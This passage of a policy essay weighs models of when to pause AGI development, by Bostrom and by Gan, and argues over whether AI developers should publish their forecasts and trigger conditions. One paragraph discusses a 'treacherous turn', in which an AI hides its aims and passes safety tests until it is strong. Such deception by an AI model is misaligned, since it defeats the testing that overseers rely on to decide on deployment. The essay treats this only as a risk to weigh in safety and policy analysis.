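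Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This resembles OpenAI's 2023 plan to move quickly and slow down later, but he bases it on the deaths that delay causes and the research that AGI makes possible. His advice also requires that somebody can pause at the end. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its own lead by pausing, but accepts that leads last only a few months. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, people may decide that a pause that came too early was pointless and refuse to pause later, and a pause that exempts national security may push AI work into military programmes. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

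Bostrom's model assumes a burst of safety progress after AGI, but this is a guess, and it depends on what researchers can learn from the system. In one version, they test AGI repeatedly, and the chance that it fails a test equals the real risk of launching it. Developers can then launch early if the results are good and later if they are bad. But an AI that hid its aims until it was strong, as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn", would pass the tests, so the best policy in the model would be to launch it sooner.

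The pause may also be more dangerous than he mostly assumes, because people might misuse AI that is close to AGI or go to war over it. If the death rate doubles once AGI is possible, the nine-month pause above shrinks to less than four months.

### People who do not exist yet

The main objection to Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is that it leaves out future generations. In the comments on it, Jan Kulveit wrote that even people now alive want things that a count of healthy years doesn't capture, such as for their children to live happily or for the world not to end. Another commenter thought the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. The mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, which he found abhorrent in the present circumstances (Häggström, *Full speed ahead*).

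Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this moral view all things considered. He thought it was worth working out separately because it might be one part of a more plausible view. He had also meant to study the question in terms of minimising existential risk, but left that for later.

Bostrom's formula can give a much longer optimal wait if we change it to count only whether humanity survives. Suppose other threats carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. That figure replaces the death rate before launch, and the death rate after launch drops out. If launching today carries a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait is about 29 years, until the risk is below 1%, compared with eight months under Bostrom's own inputs.

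But counting future people doesn't always rule out taking risks. Binder (2021) modeled the same trade-off earlier in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely.

### Gan's model of takeoff

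Bostrom treats the launch as a single event, whereas Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models danger that builds up month by month during takeoff. Takeoff begins with the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Gan, who works at Texas A&M University, used the same model in two other preprints in November 2026.

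A company in the model divides its compute between serving customers, making AI more capable and safety research. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during takeoff, and it rises faster as compute grows and as AI helps with the research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later system less dangerous. The hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet, is

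hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where speed is how fast capability is rising. The two terms in brackets are the state and step risks from Bostrom's 2014 book. The first is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use for a month, and the second is the danger of making it more capable. At full speed, the danger of each small gain in capability rises exponentially, so it is nine times as high at the end of takeoff as at the beginning. Safety knowledge works in the other direction, and each additional 0.69 of S halves the hazard rate.

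Adding up the hazard rate over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to H = 1.39. Halving H to 0.69 lowers the probability to 50%, and halving it again lowers it to 29%.

Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by AI Futures. Takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so Gan allows at most 12 months of delay. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that half of it normally goes to capability research and 5% to safety. As a result, the last three months contain the second half of the rise in capability and three quarters of the danger. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not estimates.

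The model also requires an estimate of how much safety research reduces risk. AI Futures had judged that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research continuing and compute held constant. For the pause to have that effect, each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve months of research then cut H from 1.39 to 0.49. Existing AI adds about 0.02 during the pause, bringing H to 0.51, which corresponds to a 40% probability of catastrophe.

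Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The model therefore provides no independent evidence of that effect. It is more useful for comparing pauses at different times and under different rules.

### Early pauses and late pauses

A short pause at any point in takeoff lowers cumulative hazard by roughly this amount for each month it lasts:

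m × A − w

A one-month pause lowers the total hazard by mA − w, where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from existing AI. At the start of takeoff, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As AI becomes more capable, w rises and A shrinks. If the company keeps its usual level of safety research, a pause begins to do more harm than good just before month 16. In the extreme case, a one-month pause just before the end would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 86%, because people would live with very dangerous AI for another month and the new knowledge would have no remaining hazard to reduce.

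The case against late pauses depends on the assumption that the danger ends when takeoff does. Gan justifies this on the grounds that AI that outperforms top experts and is still under human control might help align its successors. If those successors would also be dangerous, a late pause is worth more than the model implies, because more of the danger is still ahead.

Gan finds that the best time to pause is the start of takeoff, which in his model begins only once AI can do all software engineering. That is fairly close to Bostrom's finding that the best time is usually after AGI exists, and neither result supports having paused in 2023. But Bostrom mostly assumes that AGI does no harm while people study it, and that safety research speeds up once they can study it.

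Gan tested the second idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The table shows the best time for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its research compute into safety.

| Safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Probability of catastrophe |
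|---|---|---|---|
| No more productive | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% |
| No more productive | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Waiting several months is worthwhile only if both changes happen together. Amodei's comparison of early alignment research to studying bacteria implies something like this. Even then, the best pause starts about halfway through takeoff, but pausing at the beginning instead adds only about three percentage points of risk.

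### Chips that accumulate during a pause

In Gan's model, compute keeps growing while a company pauses, so after a year the company has four times as much. This is the overhang that critics of the 2023 pause proposal feared. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so a company that went back to using its usual share of compute for research would resume at twice its earlier speed. According to the model's equations, it would finish takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause would delay the end of takeoff by only about five months.

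Gan proposes making the company repeat its original schedule a year late. It would then need only an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, and could use the rest for safety research. That would include the extra chips that made a pause look dangerous in the 2023 debate, but somebody would have to enforce the schedule. Even without enforcement, the overhang isn't disastrous in this model. A 12-month pause with extra safety research leaves a 15% risk if the company repeats the old schedule and 20% if it resumes with its full research share. Part of that difference arises because Gan starts the pause six weeks later in the second case.

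Gan also asks whether a government could promise to limit both danger and delay. The limit on danger is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and takeoff may last at most 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, the last system's hazard would be 57 times the total allowed, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, so the work would take about 17 months, which is within the 30-month limit.

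If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule could meet both promises. Spending the first year entirely on safety and then repeating the old schedule would meet them if productivity were at least 69% of the assumed level, with an 8% risk of catastrophe at 69%, but customers would get no service for 30 months. At the assumed productivity, a version with only 7.5 months of safety research would also meet both promises.

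### Racing companies and rival countries

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the model. Three companies each gain by finishing first, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all. If they race, takeoff lasts 18 months and has the usual 75% risk. If a common rule limits their research compute to the level that is best for them jointly, takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. That level leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else, so a government that counted this harm might want an even slower takeoff.

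By the model's equations, such a slow takeoff would require each company to cut capability research from 50% of its compute to about 0.06%, because compute keeps doubling. Halving the share to 25% would lengthen takeoff only from 18 months to 22. Any cap that stays at a fixed percentage has this problem, because it allows more research as companies buy more chips.

At racing speed, each month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.083. A company that cared only about getting its reward soon and about its own share of the danger would accept a month's delay for a reduction of less than 0.01. Gan concludes that companies don't slow down because they are competing to be first. But Gan set the strength of this motive to make companies in the model race at the assumed speed, so the result doesn't show how strong the motive is in real companies.

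A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the risk only to about 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects the audits in the White House accord will not slow the race. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead and all would slow down. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

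Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because about four fifths of its progress initially comes from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of these left to copy as the gap closes. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly limit on the leader's risk can make the world less safe even though it makes the leader safer. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, when a follower that catches up would also have highly capable AI. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's.

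If both countries pause, their growing stocks of chips make cheating easier. At first the follower would need 12 months to secretly reach the level at which the frontier was frozen, but after two years it would need less than six. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so both countries need more expensive monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. AI Futures' Plan A includes a five-year pause, so on these assumptions it would need much better terms.

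### What the proposed measures would buy

Lifland reports AI Futures' estimates that Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would cause much shorter delays. The 60 to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic adopted would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout takeoff. The table shows how much each measure would delay the point when AI can do nearly all white-collar work, which is the end of takeoff in Gan's model. The last column is a rough conversion that treats each delay as a pause of the same length at the start of Gan's takeoff. It probably overstates the measures' benefit, because the earliest months are the most valuable in that model.

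| Measure | Estimated delay | Probability of catastrophe, starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 60–64% |
| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | 72% |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Just under 75% |

For the last measure, AI Futures estimated the delay until dangerous capabilities in general and thought the figure was slightly too low. All the delays are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The first row also assumes that the government imposes the waiting period in January 2027 and applies it to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

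The delays are short because other research continues in the meantime. By the same conversion, a one-year pause would lower the probability to 40%, and a two-year pause to 18%. If these inputs are right, Amodei was right that a year or two of delay could greatly reduce the risk, but his waiting period would provide only a few months of delay.

### How productive safety research is

The answer is most sensitive to the productivity of safety research, which Gan says nobody has measured. The table shows how this productivity changes the effect of a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, assuming that compute stays constant and that the probability of catastrophe without the pause is 75%.

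| Later hazard removed by each month of research | Probability after a year's pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 4.2% | 57% |
| 8.3% (Gan's figure) | 40% |
| 15.8% | 17% |

The 75% is also only a judgement, and other estimates are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5–10%. But the starting risk matters less for whether to pause than whether safety research works. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the same pause still lowers it to about 10%. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause slightly increases the risk, whatever it was to begin with.

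Gan's figure of 8.3% comes entirely from AI Futures' judgement that its scheme would lower the risk to 40%. If AI Futures had said 60%, the same method would give about 3.6% a month. Gan's limit on danger would then require at least 31 months of safety research, more than the 30 months the limit on delay allows.

Bostrom's answer also depends heavily on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 75% and falls by 8.3% a month, or about 64% a year, the best delay under his formula is about 3.4 years, even though the formula counts only people now alive and overstates how many of them die each year. So anyone who accepts AI Futures' numbers has reason to want several years of delay, even if they give no weight to future generations. If safety research did nothing to lower the risk, delaying for its sake would be pointless, and people would have to decide whether to build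 superintelligence at all.

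## Whether developers should publish their views, 2018–2026

Bostrom's and Gan's answers depend on how long takeoff would last and how quickly safety research lowers the risk. AI companies have the best evidence on both, because they can see their own unreleased models and know how fast their research is going. Outsiders mostly infer the companies' expectations from speeches, blog posts and chip purchases. Some people think developers should publish their forecasts and the strategies based on them. Others fear that this would make the race worse, or doubt that a company would be honest about its own future.

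### What outsiders could do with a forecast

People can't criticise a strategy they don't know about. Altman's claim about the safest combination of timelines and takeoff took up only part of a footnote, but that was enough for Hadshar and Davidson to reconstruct the argument and for Lovely to compare it with Altman's chip plans a year later. If Altman had kept the view to himself, OpenAI might still have acted on it without anyone outside the company being able to show where it was weak.

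Governments also need to know when to prepare. Suppose preparing for AGI costs $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of damage if AGI arrives within three years, but is wasted otherwise. Preparing is then worth the money only if the chance of AGI within three years is above about 33%. A government that puts the chance at 20% does nothing. If the leading company has good private evidence that the chance is 60%, its forecast is valuable because it shows that the government should prepare.

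This works only if people believe the forecast and act on it, and they may not. A survey experiment could test part of the assumption by telling randomly assigned groups that developers expect AGI in 2028, 2035 or 2060, then comparing the groups' levels of worry and support for regulation. But a legislator who hears a forecast from a company's chief executive may react differently from a member of the public who reads one in a survey, so even a clear result would leave some doubt.

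Another reason to publish is that people can then compare a company's actions with its stated plans. Altman planned in 2023 to move quickly and slow down later. He did not say what would trigger the slowdown, so OpenAI could always say it was not yet time. A company that promised to slow down once AI did half of its research would find that harder to argue.

Finally, the public bears the risk. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon normally tells the patient the odds and asks for consent. This is a good reason for developers to publish their risk estimates and a weaker reason to publish their timelines, although people who think the risk is too high may want to know how long they have to object.

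### Reasons to keep quiet

Publishing an early date could speed up the race to build AGI. A rival that expected it in fifteen years may hurry if it learns that the leading company expects it in three, and investors may pay for more chips. The forecast would then be partly self-fulfilling, especially if people took it seriously because the company had a good track record.

But rivals learn a lot without being told. In 2023, Scott Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031 within a year or so. He attributed the change to faster progress by companies such as OpenAI, though he thought forecasters had probably overreacted. New models can evidently change people's timelines even if their developers publish no dates. And if companies that expect AGI late say so to calm everyone down, people will suspect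 that the silent ones expect it soon.

A forecast can also be an advertisement. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports a cynical suggestion by the writer Brian Chau that a company sounds boastful if it calls itself exciting, but both modest and exciting if it calls its products dangerous. Alexander wasn't sure this was too cynical, but pointed out that OpenAI had expressed concern about safety since its founding in 2015. This suspicion is a reason to ask companies for the conditions under which they would stop training as well as a date, because investors may like an early date but are less likely to welcome those conditions.

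Companies may also fear looking foolish if they are wrong. Giving probabilities reduces this risk, since a single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who admitted uncertainty. Suppose a company gives a 70% chance that AI will automate some kind of research by a certain date, a sceptic gives 20%, and it doesn't happen. The sceptic gave this outcome an 80% chance and the company gave it 30%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by less than three to one. Five such misses on independent forecasts would favour the sceptic by about 135 to one. A company should therefore lose little credibility over an occasional miss, but more if it keeps forecasting badly.

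Rivals might also learn about a company's plans from its forecasts. This is a serious worry if the company explains which method it expects to work, but a date and a probability reveal much less. A company can also share its forecasts with a regulator in confidence, which helps the government prepare but leaves outside critics with nothing to examine.

The last worry is that investors who lose money may sue a company over statements that turn out to be misleading. American law gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not for statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A company about to sell shares to the public for the first time, as Anthropic did in November 2026, therefore has a reason to be cautious about what it predicts. Saying nothing can also be risky. If a company privately expects to halt its most profitable work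 should safety research fall behind, shareholders might reasonably complain that it hid this.

These worries are a better reason for companies to publish their forecasts carefully than to withhold them. The worry that forecasts will speed up the race is the hardest to answer, because it applies even to an honest and accurate forecast. But it applies mainly to predictions of when advanced AI will arrive, so a company could still say which path it thinks is safest and what would make it slow down.

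### A promise that depends on a forecast

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It gave no date for AGI and called the timeline uncertain. But it worried that the last stage of development could become a race that left too little time for safety, so it promised to help any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, instead of competing with it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but the typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

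Under the trigger, whether OpenAI has to stop competing depends on its forecast of a rival's progress. An OpenAI researcher who thinks a rival will probably succeed within 18 months should conclude that OpenAI has to stop, while one who thinks it will take 30 months should conclude that OpenAI should carry on. OpenAI did not promise to publish its estimates of its rivals' chances, so outsiders can't tell how close it thinks the trigger is to being met.

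Such a promise also gives people a reason to bias their forecasts. OpenAI's staff would have to give up the race if they judged a rival to be close, so they have a motive to judge it further away. A rival that wanted OpenAI's help would have the opposite motive. Alexander had asked who would decide what a rival's chances were. One option is an independent panel that published its estimates every year, which would let people see how close the promise was to taking effect.

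The clause could also fail to apply in a close race. Suppose four careful rivals each have a 20% chance of building AGI within two years, and these chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 59%, but no single rival has a better-than-even chance. OpenAI could therefore keep competing with all four, even though the promise was meant to prevent such a race. A trigger based on the chance that anyone builds AGI would avoid this problem, but OpenAI would then have to decide whom to help.

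Few promises by developers include both a probability and a time period, so critics can say exactly what is wrong with those promises.

### The reception of OpenAI's 2023 post

Many readers of Altman's 2023 post were glad he had published it, even when they disagreed with him. One commended him for setting out his worldview clearly and expected posts like it to be very useful for the debate. Another called its promises "cheap words" in some sense but still thought it much better for a company's leaders to have stated their views, including that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Others thought Altman had been vague to avoid controversy. One asked whether he was giving his real opinions or trying to satisfy as many people as possible, and some continued to suspect that he was rationalising what OpenAI wanted to do anyway.

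Altman claimed that short timelines would mean less overhang, but he didn't define the term. One reader couldn't follow the claim, because overhang seemed to be largest if AGI came very soon, before developers had scaled up their training runs as far as they could. Another answered that Altman was probably thinking of a delay during which chips improved. The two were using different senses of "overhang" and had to guess which one OpenAI's strategy depended on. With a definition, they could have argued about whether the claim was true.

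Other parts of the post were hard to check for the same reason. One reader asked which work Altman meant when he said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Altman also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. That ratio would be a useful test of OpenAI's conduct if someone could measure both kinds of progress well enough to calculate it, but he did not suggest how.

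Alexander compared the post to an imaginary statement in which the oil company ExxonMobil says it cares deeply about climate change, has listened to leading environmentalists, and will do everything they ask once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased at first, but would then wonder whether there is a single point when the threat becomes real, whether that point has already passed, and whether the company will ever admit that it has.

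Astral Codex Ten also gives an objection to comparing OpenAI with an oil company. Each extra half-degree of warming does harm, whereas early chatbots may be harmless and AI may become dangerous only later, so an AI company has a better excuse for waiting. Alexander answers that even harmless chatbots do damage if they bring dangerous systems closer, because researchers then have fewer years to learn how to control them. The comparison is therefore fair to OpenAI only if one already accepts that hurrying in 2023 made the later danger worse, which the 2023 argument denied.

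Alexander didn't want people to dismiss the post. He recommended thanking OpenAI for its commitments and holding the company to them, while preparing for it to break them. He called the Charter's clause a great start and suggested that OpenAI follow it with firmer plans specifying what would trigger each commitment and what the company would then do. He compared this to ExxonMobil making a legally binding promise to change course when warming passed 1.5°C. He included a reminder to check in March 2024 whether OpenAI had followed up. By then OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework, which linked safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability but did not settle when OpenAI would stop competing with a safer rival.

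### Asking companies for their reasons

Later in 2023, the LessWrong post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* made the more specific request that companies explain their reasons for building it. Three leading companies said that misaligned AI might threaten humanity's existence, yet kept trying to build AGI without knowing how to control it. The post lists some reasons they might have: they think a less careful company would otherwise build AGI first, they fear a world with several competing powers, they worry about China, or they need today's large models to learn how to align the even larger ones that were coming anyway.

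It proposes that each company publish a statement saying that AGI is very dangerous, that the company is building it because of particular circumstances, and that it would stop if those circumstances changed. The company would also name specific observations that would make it strongly consider stopping. This is more useful than a general promise to be careful, because each reason has consequences that people can check. If a company builds AGI because China might do so first, a verified agreement that includes China should change its plans. If it builds AGI because a careless American rival might win, a law that slows every American company should have the same effect. A company that opposed both the agreement and the law would have to give a different reason for building AGI.

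One reader objected that OpenAI's 2023 post already explained why the company was building AGI. Altman had listed benefits such as greater abundance and new scientific knowledge, but he had not explained what would make OpenAI stop. The reader also doubted that the companies felt reluctant to build AGI. If the reader was right, the proposed statement would be untrue for them, and an honest company would publish a more optimistic one. That statement would still be useful because critics would know what they disagreed with.

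Another reader thought companies should begin with a page about the risks. On it, a company's leaders might put the chance that AI will kill over a billion people at 10%, and the chance that their own AI will do so within five years at 3% (both numbers are invented). The company would link to this page whenever it used a word like "catastrophe", so that readers knew what the word meant.

A page like this might lose the company customers. In the replies to *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, one commenter suggested that if OpenAI published the 10% figure while Meta called its systems broadly beneficial, businesses might prefer to buy from Meta and regulators might target OpenAI. Another replied that Amodei had already publicly put the chance of disaster at around 25% without losing Anthropic much business. Later events support this, since Anthropic's stock market listing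 set a record although Amodei had spent the autumn of 2026 warning about AI. A formal statement could still harm a company more than a remark in an interview, because a customer or a court may treat it as the company's official position.

One commenter suggested that companies could publish their views at the same time so that none suffered for going first, but thought this might raise antitrust problems. These seem smaller than the antitrust problems that pacing agreements face, because companies that publish their views together are not agreeing to produce less.

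### Planning assumptions and a warning to Washington

In 2025 Google DeepMind published the beliefs behind its safety research. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list four assumptions and explain how each affects their plans:

1. Nothing fundamental limits AI to human ability. People will therefore need help from AI to supervise systems more capable than themselves.
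2. Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, although the date is highly uncertain. The researchers therefore prefer "anytime" methods, which developers could apply quickly to the way they already train models.
3. Automated research could plausibly set off a runaway feedback loop. There might then be very little time to notice and fix problems, so AI may have to do more of the safety work.
4. Capability won't make large jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. Researchers can therefore test their methods on each generation of systems and find mistaken assumptions as they go.

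The fourth assumption is more precise than most statements about gradual takeoff. Shah and colleagues expect capability to be continuous relative to inputs but set no limit on how fast it can rise in calendar time, so they are preparing for a takeoff that may be both smooth and fast.

Linking beliefs to plans also makes the plans easier to criticise. Somebody who expects a new kind of AI to appear suddenly, as Byrnes does, can see that the plan's step-by-step testing would fail. Shah and colleagues also leave new risks specific to superintelligence for future work, but there may be little time for that if the feedback loop in their third assumption starts early.

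In a submission to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant, among other things, systems whose intellectual abilities matched or exceeded those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Supporters of disclosure want developers to give governments this kind of forecast. The submission also illustrates the worries about motives and about the race, because Anthropic used it to ask for tighter export controls and much more electricity for AI. An honest belief that powerful AI was near would explain both requests, but both would also have helped Anthropic even if powerful AI was further away.

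The forecast put powerful AI less than two years away. The typical trigger in OpenAI's Charter would have been met if OpenAI had agreed with the forecast, counted such systems as AGI, expected Anthropic to build them first, and considered Anthropic value-aligned and careful about safety. OpenAI kept competing. It may have judged, perhaps with good reason, that one or more of these conditions did not hold, but the Charter did not require it to say which.

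### Targets, measurements and a missing promise

OpenAI also began to publish dates. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might completely fail, but thought the public had an interest in knowing its goals. He accepted one of the main arguments for disclosure and applied it to the development that many researchers expect to start a fast takeoff.

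These dates are targets, which a company tries to meet, whereas a forecaster who fears a fast takeoff can hope to be wrong. A research team works harder when it has a deadline in 2028, and publishing that target may also encourage rivals to set an earlier one. But governments learn what the company is trying to do, which they could not learn from a forecast about the whole field.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It described the intern as a system that could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An outside judge would have been more convincing, since OpenAI both set the target and measured the result. The announcement is still more informative than a claim that AI is improving quickly, because people can ask to see the tasks.

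In the same month, Anthropic published the index showing that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Outsiders can use such a measurement to make their own forecasts, though they may disagree a great deal. If the share rose by another 25 percentage points in the next six months, it would reach about 51% in February 2027. If instead the ratio of work Claude leads to work it does not lead grew by the same factor as before, at least 35, the share would reach about 92%. Outsiders can't tell from two data points which projection is better, so Anthropic would have to keep publishing the index for it to be much use as a warning.

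While OpenAI became more open about dates, its promise to help a safer rival became less clear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) kept the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not mention stopping to assist another project. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which is a natural reading. But OpenAI had not clearly withdrawn the promise, since the Charter containing it was still on its website in June 2026, two months after *Our principles* appeared.

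The closest replacement is much looser. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. He doesn't give a probability, a number of years or a way to recognise such a period. There may be good reasons for the change. Euronews reports that he had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was for nobody to have the ring. A promise to help one project reach AGI first doesn't fit well with that view.

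But Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. If OpenAI had dropped the clause, this was a good opportunity to say so and explain why. A published commitment can be useful even if the company doesn't keep it. People noticed the clause was missing only because OpenAI had published it eight years earlier.

### What the law asks for

The European Union comes closest to requiring forecasts. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

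A signatory must define tiers for systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also use surveys and estimates produced with other companies, which makes it easier to avoid being the first to give an estimate alone.

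METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) helps show what this could mean in practice. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer and does not present it as ideal. In one of its tiers, a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The framework includes at least one tier beyond what the developer's models can already do, and a section for estimating when they will reach it. If a company gave a 60% chance of reaching the hacking tier by June 2027, people who saw the estimate could later check it much more easily than a claim that "powerful AI is coming soon."

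The Code requires a forecast only for the next tier, though, which is less than people need to judge takeoff. Suppose two companies both expect to reach their next tier for loss of control in 18 months. One expects the tier after that to take another three years, and the other expects it to take a month because AI will be doing the research by then. Both could give the same date to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The Code also doesn't require companies to say which path to AGI they consider safest.

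The public may not see even that date. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of approving it. Companies must publish a summary only if and as far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office also accepts that information about future developments may change. These rules address the worries about rivals and honest mistakes well and let a regulator prepare, but they do much less for outside critics or for people who want to consent to the risk. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year after they release a model, so the Office should eventually be able to compare old estimates with what happened.

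American state law seems to require less. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test whether their models have reached them, and reduce the danger. It does not appear to require an estimate of when a model will reach a threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach and does not appear to require one either. METR wrote its framework with both the European Code and SB 53 in mind, so a company that operates in both places could include European-style forecasts in the document it publishes for California.

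SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This should discourage a company from calling its models safe when it privately believes otherwise. But under this rule, a company takes a small legal risk by publishing a forecast, which it can avoid by staying silent. Requiring companies to publish forecasts, with protection for honest mistakes, would remove this advantage of silence.

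### Two statements compared

Developers' statements can differ widely. OpenAI's 2023 post is a chief executive's account of his company's strategy, while the extended abstract of Google DeepMind's 2025 paper summarizes the assumptions behind its roughly thirty authors' technical work.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Shah and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined terms** | AGI is AI generally smarter than humans. "Short" and "slow" have no lengths. | AGI at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Continuity is relative to inputs. |
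| **Probabilities** | None. AGI may come soon or far in the future. | None. Powerful AI by 2030 is "plausible". |
| **Preferred scenario** | Short timelines with slow takeoff | None stated |
| **What would change the plan** | Deployment that does more harm than good, or a safer rival close to AGI | By implication, a large jump in capability without a similar increase in inputs |

DeepMind's definitions are better because people could at least begin to test whether a system meets them, even if they disagreed about what counts as a wide range of tasks. "Generally smarter than humans" could describe a system that beats the average person or one that beats every expert. As in Cotra's examples, choosing the stricter meaning can lengthen the timeline by years and shorten the takeoff by the same amount.

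Neither statement gives a probability. One reader may take "plausible" to mean 10% and another 50%, and a government might prepare in one case but not the other. Shah and colleagues need less precision for their own purposes, because methods that developers can apply at any time are useful whether AGI has a 10% or a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. OpenAI needed more precision because its argument for hurrying depended on how much more likely a slow takeoff was with short timelines than with long ones. A difference of five percentage points would support a very different strategy from a difference of fifty.

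Only OpenAI states a preference, which left it open to years of criticism. DeepMind's researchers avoided the question by planning for a situation they might not want. Readers of their extended abstract can't tell whether the researchers would prefer AGI to arrive after 2030. They also can't tell whether Google would accept a slower schedule to delay it, since the researchers don't necessarily speak for the people who decide how many chips to buy.

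OpenAI names events that would make it change course but does not explain how to recognise the first of them. It could release a model, see both harm and benefit, and reasonably disagree with its critics about which was greater. DeepMind's condition is easier to test, because researchers can compare a new model with what its compute and earlier trends would predict. But Shah and colleagues say their approach relies on continuity, and in the extended abstract they do not say what Google would do if a model broke the trend. A developer could fill this gap by stating in advance how large a jump would make it stop training, and for how long.
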